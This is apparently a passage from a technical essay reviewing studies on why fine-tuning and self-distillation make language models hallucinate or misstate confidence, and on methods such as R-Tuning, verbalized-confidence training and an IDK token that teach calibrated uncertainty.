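Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They confirmed the loss of old facts but offered a different reason for it. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on facts the model had reliably known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy remained stable when the training data contained no unknown facts.

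To find the cause, researchers taught models made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names like "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never reduced it by more than 4.

Mixing code fragments into the names gave intermediate results. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the model's internal activity for the invented names became more similar to its activity for real cities. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. They argue that a general habit of guessing should have spread equally from both kinds of place.

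That last step is open to doubt, since a model could learn to guess a country for anything that resembles a city name without treating codes the same way. The bigger problem is that lost facts are weak evidence for Schulman's argument, whichever explanation of the loss is right. He was concerned with questions a model could never answer, whereas Kaplan's team counted facts the model used to know. Their training data in these tests also included no refusals, so it only trained a model to answer, whether or not it already knew the training facts.

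*How do language models learn facts?*, a 2025 study, found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new individuals quickly damaged its knowledge of the individuals it had already learned about. The model learned the new facts more slowly than it lost the old ones. Mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly helped.

However, Kaplan and colleagues reduced this loss from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. When they trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned the question format but just 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% of the old ones.

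They also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca data, the kind of training Schulman had warned about. Its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below where it started. This agrees with his prediction that such a model would make more mistakes, but the cause may again be interference.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, more directly measured a model's willingness to answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already learned to decline some questions, on factual questions from HotpotQA. Afterwards it was much worse at declining questions with false premises. But a simple classifier could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activity, even when the classifier had been trained on activity recorded before fine-tuning. About 60 training steps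 on data that included refusals restored much of the lost behaviour.

Shi and colleagues also restored selected parameters to their earlier values, with a small correction. This raised the F1 score on questions about invented concepts from 35 to 72. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, at 30.3% compared with 30.7%.

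So the model's behaviour changed while much of the information behind it survived, as Schulman's account implies. But questions about invented concepts can look odd, and a classifier may detect that oddness rather than what the model knows. The experiment also didn't vary whether the model knew the HotpotQA answers, so any long series of answered questions might have had the same effect.

### Known and unknown claims in ordinary instruction data

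Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, came closer to a direct test. They used Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and split each response into separate claims. For every claim that required knowledge, they wrote five questions and sampled two answers to each from the base model, Qwen3 4B. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. By this measure, the model knew 79% of the claims.

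They then built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers the model knew. After fine-tuning, Becker and colleagues asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

| Known claims in the training answers | Requests refused | Supported share of claims | Supported claims in total |
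|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models had trained on the same number of refusals, yet one refused 43% of the requests and the others almost none. Kang's results suggest why. When a model knows every claim in its training answers, only the refusals go with missing knowledge, so it can learn to refuse when it lacks the facts. Once the answers also contain claims it doesn't know, missing knowledge no longer predicts a refusal. The trivia experiment lacked this comparison, which supports Schulman's argument because training on correct claims that a model didn't know made it more likely to answer when it should have declined.

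The training answers also differed in how many claims they made, averaging 16.5 in the first set and 12.6 in the last, because unknown claims were rarer in the last set. The comparison covers just one base model and relies on automated fact-checking.

Becker and colleagues' full method removes unknown claims from the responses and substitutes a refusal if too little remains. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the supported share of claims in biographies from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The model also refused more answerable questions. In a test with nonsense words inserted into real questions, it refused 79% of the unanswerable ones, up from 51%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 68% to 63%.

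Training on the base model's own unchecked responses did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. As in the bridge example, a model trained this way learns to keep guessing.

Filtering can also be too strict. In Gekhman's experiments, the best training data consisted of facts the model got right only some of the time. Training on these instead of facts it always got right raised accuracy on other facts it sometimes got right from 60% to 70%. Gekhman and colleagues also note that Llama 3's developers took the base model's knowledge into account when they prepared its instruction data.

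### The InstructGPT objection

Another commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In one of its charts, the model with only supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than either the base model or the versions with reinforcement learning. If supervised training teaches models to make things up and reinforcement learning corrects this, that model should have made things up more often than the others.

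However, the chart doesn't test the argument. OpenAI counted made-up information only in tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt contains the facts, and found a rate of 21% for InstructGPT, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In these tasks the annotator and the model work from the same text, so the annotator's answer need not contain any facts that the model lacks. Goldberg had excluded this kind of request from his argument.

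The chart also combines models of different sizes. According to a reply on the same page, the supervised model has a small advantage, and only at the largest size.

Reinforcement learning in InstructGPT also differed from the kind Schulman and Goldberg recommended. Annotators ranked responses, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. An annotator who doesn't notice a false claim can't mark it down. Schulman said that such a reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, but doesn't usefully measure how much more correct that answer is.

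A more relevant comparison comes from OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. When Becker's team asked these versions for the same 500 biographies, which the models had to write from memory, the results were as follows:

| Stage of training | Requests refused | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 30.7% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 200 | 45.7% |
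| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 51.8% |

Schulman's argument predicts this order, although most of the new refusals appeared with preference tuning, before reinforcement learning. The stages also used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. On a broader set of 500 subjects, many of them easier for the model, the supported share hardly changed, at 77.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 76.6% after DPO and 78.5% after reinforcement learning.

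## Imitating a writer who has more or less information than the model

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers had to estimate which facts a model already knew before they could say how much more the annotator knew. A newer method lets them set this difference in knowledge by using one model as both writer and learner, with extra information in the prompt only when it acts as the writer. The writer and learner start with the same skills and stored facts, so any initial difference in how sure they sound comes from the prompt.

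In self-distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, which is a copy of the same model given extra information. Developers use this method to improve a model without needing a larger one to teach it. In mathematics, the extra information is usually a worked solution.

### Reasoning with the solution at hand

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how giving a model a solution changes its reasoning. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, solved in one to four of eight attempts. They had it solve these again with different amounts of help and counted ten words that they treat as markers of uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check". The last column shows their average count of these words divided by the average length.

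| Help in the prompt | Correct | Tokens per response | Markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution at hand | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the markers fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. Most of this drop comes from shorter responses, since a response of 1,873 tokens would contain about 26 markers at the original rate. The rate itself also fell by two-thirds.

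The write-up row is hard to explain if the markers reflect doubt about the answer. A write-up normally includes the final answer, and this one raised accuracy from 30% to 78%, yet the model used the markers almost as often as it did without it. They became rare only when the prompt supplied reasoning to follow. Many of them may therefore be part of searching for a solution, where "wait" introduces a check and "alternatively" a new approach.

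Kim's group also found that the model's next-token probabilities were about 3.5 times as spread out at the markers as elsewhere, measured by entropy. They take this as a sign that the markers appear where the model is uncertain. They may be right, but a model choosing between two methods would also spread its probabilities, even if it were sure both would work.

### What the student loses

To find out what a student learns from such responses, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 correct responses written without help, and separately on 800 correct responses written with the full solution at hand. They tested both versions on problems from American mathematics competitions (AIME and AMC) and on a broader set, MATH500:

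| Test | Before fine-tuning | After unguided responses | After solution-guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Kim and colleagues argue that the damage occurred because the guided responses taught the student to reason in a way that relies on a solution it doesn't have. Wrong answers can't explain it, because every training response was correct. The same problem arises with the programmer who had the error log, because a model that imitates her will always respond without requesting the log.

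However, the guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000. A model trained on short responses will stop sooner, and would probably do worse on hard problems even if those responses expressed as much doubt per sentence as the long ones. A comparison with short unguided responses would separate the effect of length from the effect of expressed doubt.

Developers more often use a version called on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token. For a token the student has written, the teacher's signal is

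log P(token | problem, solution, text so far) − log P(token | problem, text so far)

If the student gives "maybe" a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 1%, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the word rarer. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review by Robert and Qader (2026), describes the signal as rewarding words that the solution already implies and penalising words of deliberation. This agrees with Kim's measurements, in which the disagreement between teacher and student was 1.9 to 6.8 times the average at the markers, and largest at "Hmm".

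After this training with the full solution, the DeepSeek model lost about 41% of its score on AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B, reasoning at length, lost 12%, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, raised the DeepSeek model's score from 54.7% to 56.0%.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether losing the markers caused the harm. They repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty on each of the ten words, even when the response was correct. Accuracy fell, although less than under self-distillation, and they call this causal evidence. It does show that a model reasons worse when training discourages these words. But the responses also became shorter, and a model that avoids writing "check" or "alternatively" may check less and try fewer alternatives. Penalising ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the harm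 comes from penalising any common words.

Another of their tests suggests that expressions of uncertainty matter less than the search behind them. They gave the teacher the solution but told it to include as much uncertainty as possible. Its responses averaged 31.4 uncertainty markers, or about 10 per 1,000 tokens, much closer to the unguided rate of 14. Students trained with this prompt did slightly better than those trained with the original, but they still lost much of their accuracy.

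The teacher's effect on the markers also doesn't predict where training does harm. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B in two ways, with the student either answering directly or reasoning at length. Giving the teacher the solution lowered its probability for words such as "wait", "but" and "check" in both cases. Yet the first kind of training raised accuracy and the second reduced it.

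In four more runs, they excluded the markers from the training loss or gave them less weight. The student's use of the markers changed by about 1% at most, and its accuracy did not improve. This is weaker evidence against Kim's explanation than it may seem, because all four runs used direct answers, where training was already helping. A better test would exclude or down-weight the markers in the runs that lost accuracy.

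Both groups measured accuracy, not calibration. A student that writes fewer markers and solves fewer problems may also be overconfident, but that depends on the probability it assigns to its answers being right. Kim's group found that the DeepSeek model's average token entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248 and interpreted this as a real reduction in the model's uncertainty. But token entropy also includes uncertainty about wording. It would have been more informative to sample final answers before and after training and compare their frequencies with accuracy.

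### Averaging over solutions the student cannot see

A perfectly trained student should in one sense be less certain than its teacher. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) analysed training with the forward KL divergence, which measures how badly the student's probabilities predict the teacher's tokens. They proved that the best student gives each token the teacher's probability averaged over all the solutions possible given what the student can see. The derivation for human writers averages over hidden knowledge in the same way.

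Their proof also shows that the average is at least as spread out as the teacher's own probabilities typically are. Even the best student has some loss left, equal to the information that the teacher's next token carries about the hidden solution. In the bridge example, suppose the teacher has the construction records and the student can only narrow the date to 20 equally likely years. The best student gives each year 5%, and its remaining loss on the year is log 20, or about 3.0.

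But the averaging doesn't restore the hedges. As with human writers, if the teacher hedges 1% of the time whatever the records contain, the best student will too, however unsure it is of the year.

The choice of loss can make this worse. Some methods use the reverse KL divergence, which weights the disagreement by the student's probabilities. A short calculation shows that the best student then follows the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities:

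q(x) ∝ exp( Σₕ P(h) log P(x | h) )

Here h is the solution, which the teacher has but the student doesn't, and both can use the text so far. Suppose the teacher hedges 50% of the time for half of the possible solutions and 1% of the time for the other half. With forward KL, the best student hedges 25.5% of the time, but with reverse KL it hedges only about 9% of the time. Under reverse KL, the student hedges less in all the cases it can't tell apart because the teacher almost never hedges in some of them.

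Token entropy doesn't change in the same direction in every experiment. In Hossain's experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the student's entropy reached 0.70 under ordinary self-distillation and 0.49 under a modified method. In Kim's experiments, self-distillation lowered the DeepSeek model's entropy and left Qwen3-8B's almost unchanged when that model answered directly. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to either group's training, because Kim's group used a loss that combines the two directions of KL divergence, and Hossain's used forward KL but capped each token's contribution.

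Hossain and colleagues also measured where the hidden solution makes a difference. They cut off a student's attempts partway and let the model continue with or without the solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had ended correctly, it did so 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. The risk of copying confidence the student has no basis for should therefore be greatest on problems it fails. These were most of the training data, since only 28% of the student's training attempts reached a correct answer. Most of the others ran out of space.

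The modified method trains only on the student's attempts that reached a correct answer, and replaces the worked solution with another of the student's attempts, usually an unsuccessful one. Across three competitions, it beat ordinary self-distillation by an average of 0.6 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.9 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.1 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The 0.6-point gain could be due to chance. The method selects text using a record of what this particular student gets right, but it trains the student to solve problems, not to state its confidence.

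### Where an informed teacher helps

In chemistry, tool use and programming, the method Kim's group tested had already produced higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning, with shorter responses and fewer uncertainty markers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from the mathematics results to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six types, and the programming test used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. The mathematics data had 14,000 different problems, and the evaluation used new ones.

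The researchers checked this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores, and responses became up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning. Performance on unseen problems fell most with the smallest training sets. A student that has learned a narrow task no longer needs to search for a method. Its more assured wording may be justified on that task, but using the same wording on unfamiliar problems causes trouble.

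Extra information also helps when the student can later get it another way. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan trips and handle customer requests using tools. The teacher was also given a record or summary of what a stronger model had done. Their main method trained teacher and student together, rewarding the teacher for success but penalising it for straying too far from what the student would do. This outperformed the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and the improvement extended to other tool-use tasks.

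One of their examples suggests why. The hint is to look up a customer's ID from an email address and then use that ID to retrieve the orders. A student without the hint can still make both lookups, much as the self-driving car with enough cameras could work out when a horn would sound. A student facing a competition problem, however, has no comparable tool for finding the missing solution.

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 forms of extra information given to the teacher on three sets of agent tasks. How much the information improved the teacher's performance didn't reliably indicate how much the student would gain. A better indicator was whether it changed the teacher's predictions where the student had made mistakes. Models that reason at length benefited less consistently. Robert and Qader describe a similar split in work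 by Kaur and colleagues, where the same information reduced the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% but helped ordinary instruction-tuned models.

Some of the improvement doesn't come from the extra information. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues gave the teacher no solution, Qwen3-1.7B still gained 1.8 percentage points. It gained 1.7 when the teacher had the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 when the teacher had a polished solution to the right one. In these runs, the teacher scored the replies with its reasoning mode on, while the student wrote them with that mode off, so the student could learn from that difference even when the teacher had no solution.

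### Stated confidence after training with an informed teacher

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured stated confidence directly. They had two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, end each response with a confidence between 0 and 1, then trained them with two kinds of self-distillation. The teacher's prompt included a correct response from the dataset in SDFT, and one of the student's own successful attempts in SDPO. The gap in the table is average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

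| Model and task | Confidence before | After SDFT | After SDPO | Gap before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 89.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen, tool use | 97.1% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 83.1% | 88.2% | 94.9% | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo, tool use | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

Stated confidence rose after self-distillation in all eight of Zhang, Peng and colleagues' comparisons, but accuracy rose by more. The models were still overconfident after training, but less so than before, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse.

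They also trained the models with ordinary reinforcement learning, without an informed teacher. This produced higher calibration error than SDPO in three of four cases. So there is little sign that the teacher's extra information made the models more overconfident on the tasks they had trained on.

The results on a new task fit the imitation argument better. After SDFT on tool use, Olmo's accuracy in chemistry fell slightly, from 33.8% to 32.9%, while its average stated confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about eight percentage points. For Qwen, accuracy rose from 30.9% to 36.7% and confidence from 89.7% to 96.1%, so the gap barely changed.

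Even this result may have a simpler cause. In the example SDFT prompt that Zhang, Peng and colleagues print, the correct response shown to the teacher already ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The student may have learned to write that number because the teacher was copying it, whether or not having the solution made the teacher more confident. Repeating the training without the number in the prompt would test this. The objection applies less to SDPO, where the number comes from the student's own attempt and is 0.8 in the printed example, but the researchers tested only SDFT on a new task.

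The group also checked how often a correct response received a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen on tool use, SDFT reduced this from 39.6% of pairs to 8.5%. A tie does not count as higher, and a model that states nearly 100% every time produces many ties. The percentage fell in two of the eight comparisons and rose in six, so the informed teacher did not consistently make confidence less useful for spotting errors.

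There is even less evidence about teachers that are larger models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that whether calibration transfers to smaller student agents is largely untested. It predicts that a measure of reliability tuned on the teacher will overestimate the student's reliability in situations that only the teacher can handle.

### When the writer knows less

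A less informed writer should have the opposite effect. If a model imitates the beginners on the mushroom forum, it should hedge about species it can identify. There is very little evidence on this. The best-known experiments with weaker writers measured the student model's skill and did not involve hedges or stated percentages.

*Transcendence*, a 2024 study by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. The model played at a level of about 1500 when the researchers sampled its moves at a low temperature, which makes likely choices more likely. At temperature T, a choice with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). Weak players make different mistakes but often agree on a good move, so favouring the most common move removes many of the mistakes.

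A low temperature would not remove a shared habit of hedging. Suppose beginners hedge 60% of the time and the model has learned to do the same. If a single choice decides whether a reply has a hedge, a temperature of 0.5 raises the rate to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. At a temperature near zero, the model would almost always hedge, even when it knew the answer. If the beginners hedged 40% of the time, it would almost never hedge, even when it didn't know the answer.

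In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 became more accurate than the model that labelled its data. It came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the loss included a term that let it keep its confident predictions where they disagreed with the labels. A strong student therefore doesn't have to copy all of a weak teacher's mistakes. But the labels contained only answers, so the student had no hedges to copy.

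The trivia experiment by Kang's group comes closer to testing this, because the model trained on randomly placed "I don't know" labels also said "I don't know" to questions it could answer. But a real writer who knows less than the model would not express doubt at random, and those doubts would partly overlap with the model's own.

A direct test would need two models of different strengths. Researchers could collect the weaker model's answers to a large set of questions, add a hedge to each wrong one, and fine-tune the stronger model on the resulting text. They would then give the stronger model new questions, including some that only it could answer and some that neither model could. If it hedged about equally often on both kinds, it would have learned to express the weaker model's uncertainty. If it hedged mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong, it would have connected the hedges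 to its own knowledge.

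## Supervised training on the model's own record of right answers

A developer can try to teach a model to hedge on its own mistakes by having it answer a set of questions, grading the answers, and training it to state a confidence based on the grades. The model still learns by imitation, but the confidence in the training text depends on what the model got right. Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 in 2022, and believed theirs was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words.

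### GPT-3's marks in arithmetic

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" uses arithmetic because what is hard for GPT-3 differs from what is hard for people. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people on questions like 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied people's confidence, it would sound sure of its answers to such questions and often be wrong.

The training questions covered addition, subtraction, rounding and number sequences. Lin's team divided them into about 100 types by operation, number of digits and format, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type, about 10,000 in all. They then labeled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 19% of the questions of one type right, every answer of that type was followed by "Confidence: 19%", whether it was right or wrong. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to write this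 number after its answer.

Lin and colleagues tested the result on two sets of unfamiliar questions. Multiply-divide had one right answer per question. Multi-answer had many, as in "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on Multi-answer, so good calibration there required higher confidence than it had usually seen in training. The team kept GPT-3's original answers and scored only the confidence. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

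| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| One of five names | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The constant in the last row is the value that scored best on the training questions. The stated percentages easily beat it on Multi-answer, although GPT-3 was still underconfident. On Multiply-divide, the constant did as well as the stated percentages, partly because GPT-3's accuracy there was close to its accuracy on the training questions.

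The results also depended on the training set. When Lin's team trained GPT-3 on Multiply-divide, its percentages scored 0.363 on Multi-answer, not much better than the answer probability (0.374) or a constant (0.401). GPT-3 was so bad at multiplication and division that the training labels rarely exceeded 50%.

The second row comes from a version with five levels of confidence. The team first called the levels "lowest" to "highest", then replaced these with the arbitrary names john, sam, matt, dan and tom, which worked very slightly better. People don't use "sam" to express less confidence than "dan", so GPT-3 must have learned this scale from the training labels. This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to state confidence in terms that don't follow human usage, although a user would need a key to the names.

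### Copied probabilities and difficulty cues

Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 did not simply learn to put its token probabilities into words. They point out that its stated confidence scored better than its answer probability on Multi-answer, and that on Multiply-divide the errors of the two measures were only moderately correlated across question types.

The first comparison favours stated confidence because a model that can name many primes divides its probability among them. It may give "7" a low probability while being certain that 7 is prime. On Multiply-divide, where this problem does not arise, the answer probability had the lowest error of all. GPT-3 evidently did not just copy this probability when stating its confidence, though copying it would have lowered its error on that test.

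GPT-3 could also have learned that long numbers and certain operations are hard. To test this, Lin's team fitted a logistic regression to the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The regression scored 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide.

GPT-3 beat the regression both when it gave its confidence as a percentage and when it used one of five names, but the margins differed. The paper's main results table gives the scores for percentages, while the table with the regression gives those for names, under a heading that doesn't mention the difference. An appendix shows which scores are which. With names, GPT-3 beat the regression by 0.050 on Multiply-divide but by only 0.007 on Multi-answer. With percentages, the margins were 0.022 and 0.077. The regression's three crude cues therefore don't account for all of GPT-3's performance, but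 GPT-3 may have used subtler ones, such as how many digits have to be carried.

GPT-3 probably did not learn its cues from the fine-tuning data. It was almost as well calibrated with no fine-tuning and 50 labelled examples in the prompt, which cover very little of the range of questions. A simple predictor fitted to GPT-3's internal representations of questions and answers also carried over to Multiply-divide, with a score of 0.140. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 learned to express uncertainty it already had, but the same evidence would fit a model that had already learned which sums are difficult.

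They concede that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs, but they consider this unlikely if the calibration holds across diverse questions. In their experiment, the person to imitate would be an observer who has seen GPT-3's marks and knows which types of sum it gets wrong, because the labels are exactly what such an observer would write.

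### An average over a type of question

A self-referential target is a label that would differ for another model. The labels in this experiment only partly fit that definition. A model with different accuracies would get different labels, but two models with the same accuracy on every question type would get identical labels, even if they failed on different questions. Lin and colleagues give the example of "10 × 10 = 100", which could get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

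A label of this kind can even penalise a model for stating its confidence more accurately. Suppose GPT-3 answers two questions of one type and gets one right, so both labels are 50%. If it gives 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one, its true Brier score is zero, but its squared distance from the labels is 0.25. To limit this problem, Lin's team stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when the true Brier score on the training questions had stopped improving.

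The same limit applies to the famous and obscure bridges. Counting lucky guesses, the model is right about 72% of the time on the famous ones and 15% on the obscure ones. If it learns to state these two percentages, it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. If it stated 100% for the dates it knows and 5% for its guesses, the score would be 0.03.

Using averages as labels does solve a problem with log loss, however. If the labels were "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones, a model that is right 40% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are right would minimise log loss by writing "100%" four times in ten and "0%" the rest of the time. It would imitate the labels as it imitates writers' hedges. If every label is the average, "40%", the model learns to write "40%".

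Later methods keep this advantage without relying on question types. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) samples several answers to each question and uses the share that are right as the label. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses single right or wrong outcomes but replaces log loss with a form of the Brier score, computed from the probabilities the model gives to different confidence levels. The model then minimizes its expected loss by choosing the level closest to its real chance of being right. Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule has the same aim and rewards the model based on how well its stated confidence matches the outcome.

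Wang, Luo and colleagues, whose measurements showed how rarely reasoning models state low confidence, combine both kinds of label in a method called CalibSFT. They sample 50 responses per question and label each one halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own mark:

label = ½ · (share of the 50 that are right) + ½ · (1 if this response is right, otherwise 0)

If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones are labeled 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, which average to the true rate of 0.4. They proved that under a proper scoring rule these labels leave the best confidence for the question unchanged. But the fine-tuning uses log loss on the written number, so a model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones will alternate between high and low values. That matters less than it would in a finished model, because the method only prepares models for reinforcement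 learning and is meant to make them try a wider range of values.

Labels can also come from the model's internal activity. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) takes reasoning the model has already written, replaces the percentages in it with a simple predictor's estimate based on this activity, and fine-tunes the model on the result. In one example, "95%" became "73%".

### "I am sure" and "I am unsure"

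In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) labelled individual questions using the base model's single answer to each. If that answer matched the dataset's, they added "I am sure" to the training text. Otherwise, they added "I am unsure".

They added these words after the dataset's answer, not the model's own. If the model had got a bridge's date wrong, the training text gave the right date followed by "I am unsure", and the log loss covered both. Since the answer before the label was always correct, the label applied to the question. Training also taught the model the correct date while teaching it to say it was unsure.

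Zhang, Diao and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones. With R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU subjects left out of training, it scored 77.4%, compared with 67.4%. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the gain was below half a point for all three models tested. On ParaRel subjects left out of training, LLaMA-7B did worse with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning (74.6% versus 78.1%).

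Another version of the method needs no answer key. The model answered each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers were labelled "I am unsure". This version scored higher than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons. Its labels depend entirely on the model's own behaviour, but if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the label treats the model as sure of it.

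Another of their checks suggests that the original "I am unsure" labels partly mark questions that are hard for models in general, which makes them less specific to the model than they appear. When GPT-3.5, a stronger model, was given the same questions, its answers varied more on those the smaller model had got wrong in 13 of 15 combinations of dataset and model. Zhang, Diao and colleagues describe these questions as intrinsically more difficult.

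One wrong answer is also weak evidence that a model doesn't know something. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples five answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B and adds a marker for "I don't know" only if all five are wrong. It also gives more weight in training to questions the model already answers well. Its published figures imply these rates for the marker on new questions:

| Test | R-Tuning: right answers marked | R-Tuning: wrong answers marked | New method: right answers marked | New method: wrong answers marked |
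|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 50% | 90% | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 75% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | 44% | 74% | 4% | 22% |

The new method marked far fewer right answers as uncertain, but it also left many more wrong ones unmarked. Much of the difference comes from using the marker less often. In medicine, R-Tuning's marker was of very little use to a reader because it appeared on most right answers too.

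How answers are marked also affects the labels. The model failed all five attempts on 67% of the HaluEval questions when its answers had to match the dataset's exactly, but on 48% when another language model judged them. In a sample of 500 answers, that judge agreed with a human annotator 93% of the time, while exact matching agreed only 63% of the time. With exact matching, many questions would have been labelled "unknown" just because the model worded a correct answer differently from the dataset.

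### An "I don't know" token in next-token prediction

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, changed the pretraining objective itself. They added one token to the vocabulary, IDK, and continued training on ordinary text from the Pile. Whenever the model's most probable token is not the one the writer used, part of the target moves to IDK:

target = (1 − λ) · writer's token + λ · IDK

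λ = ½ · (1 − p(writer's token) / p(most probable token))

Suppose the text says a bridge opened in 1911, and the model gives 1911 a probability of 0.1 and 1912 a probability of 0.4. If each year is one token, λ is ½ · (1 − 0.1/0.4), or 0.375. The training target is 62.5% for 1911 and 37.5% for IDK. If 1911 had been the model's first choice, λ would be zero, and an extra penalty would discourage the model from using IDK at all.

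The label comes from the model's prediction at that moment, so it is always current. If the model learns the date, training stops pushing it towards IDK. No one has to write questions or mark answers.

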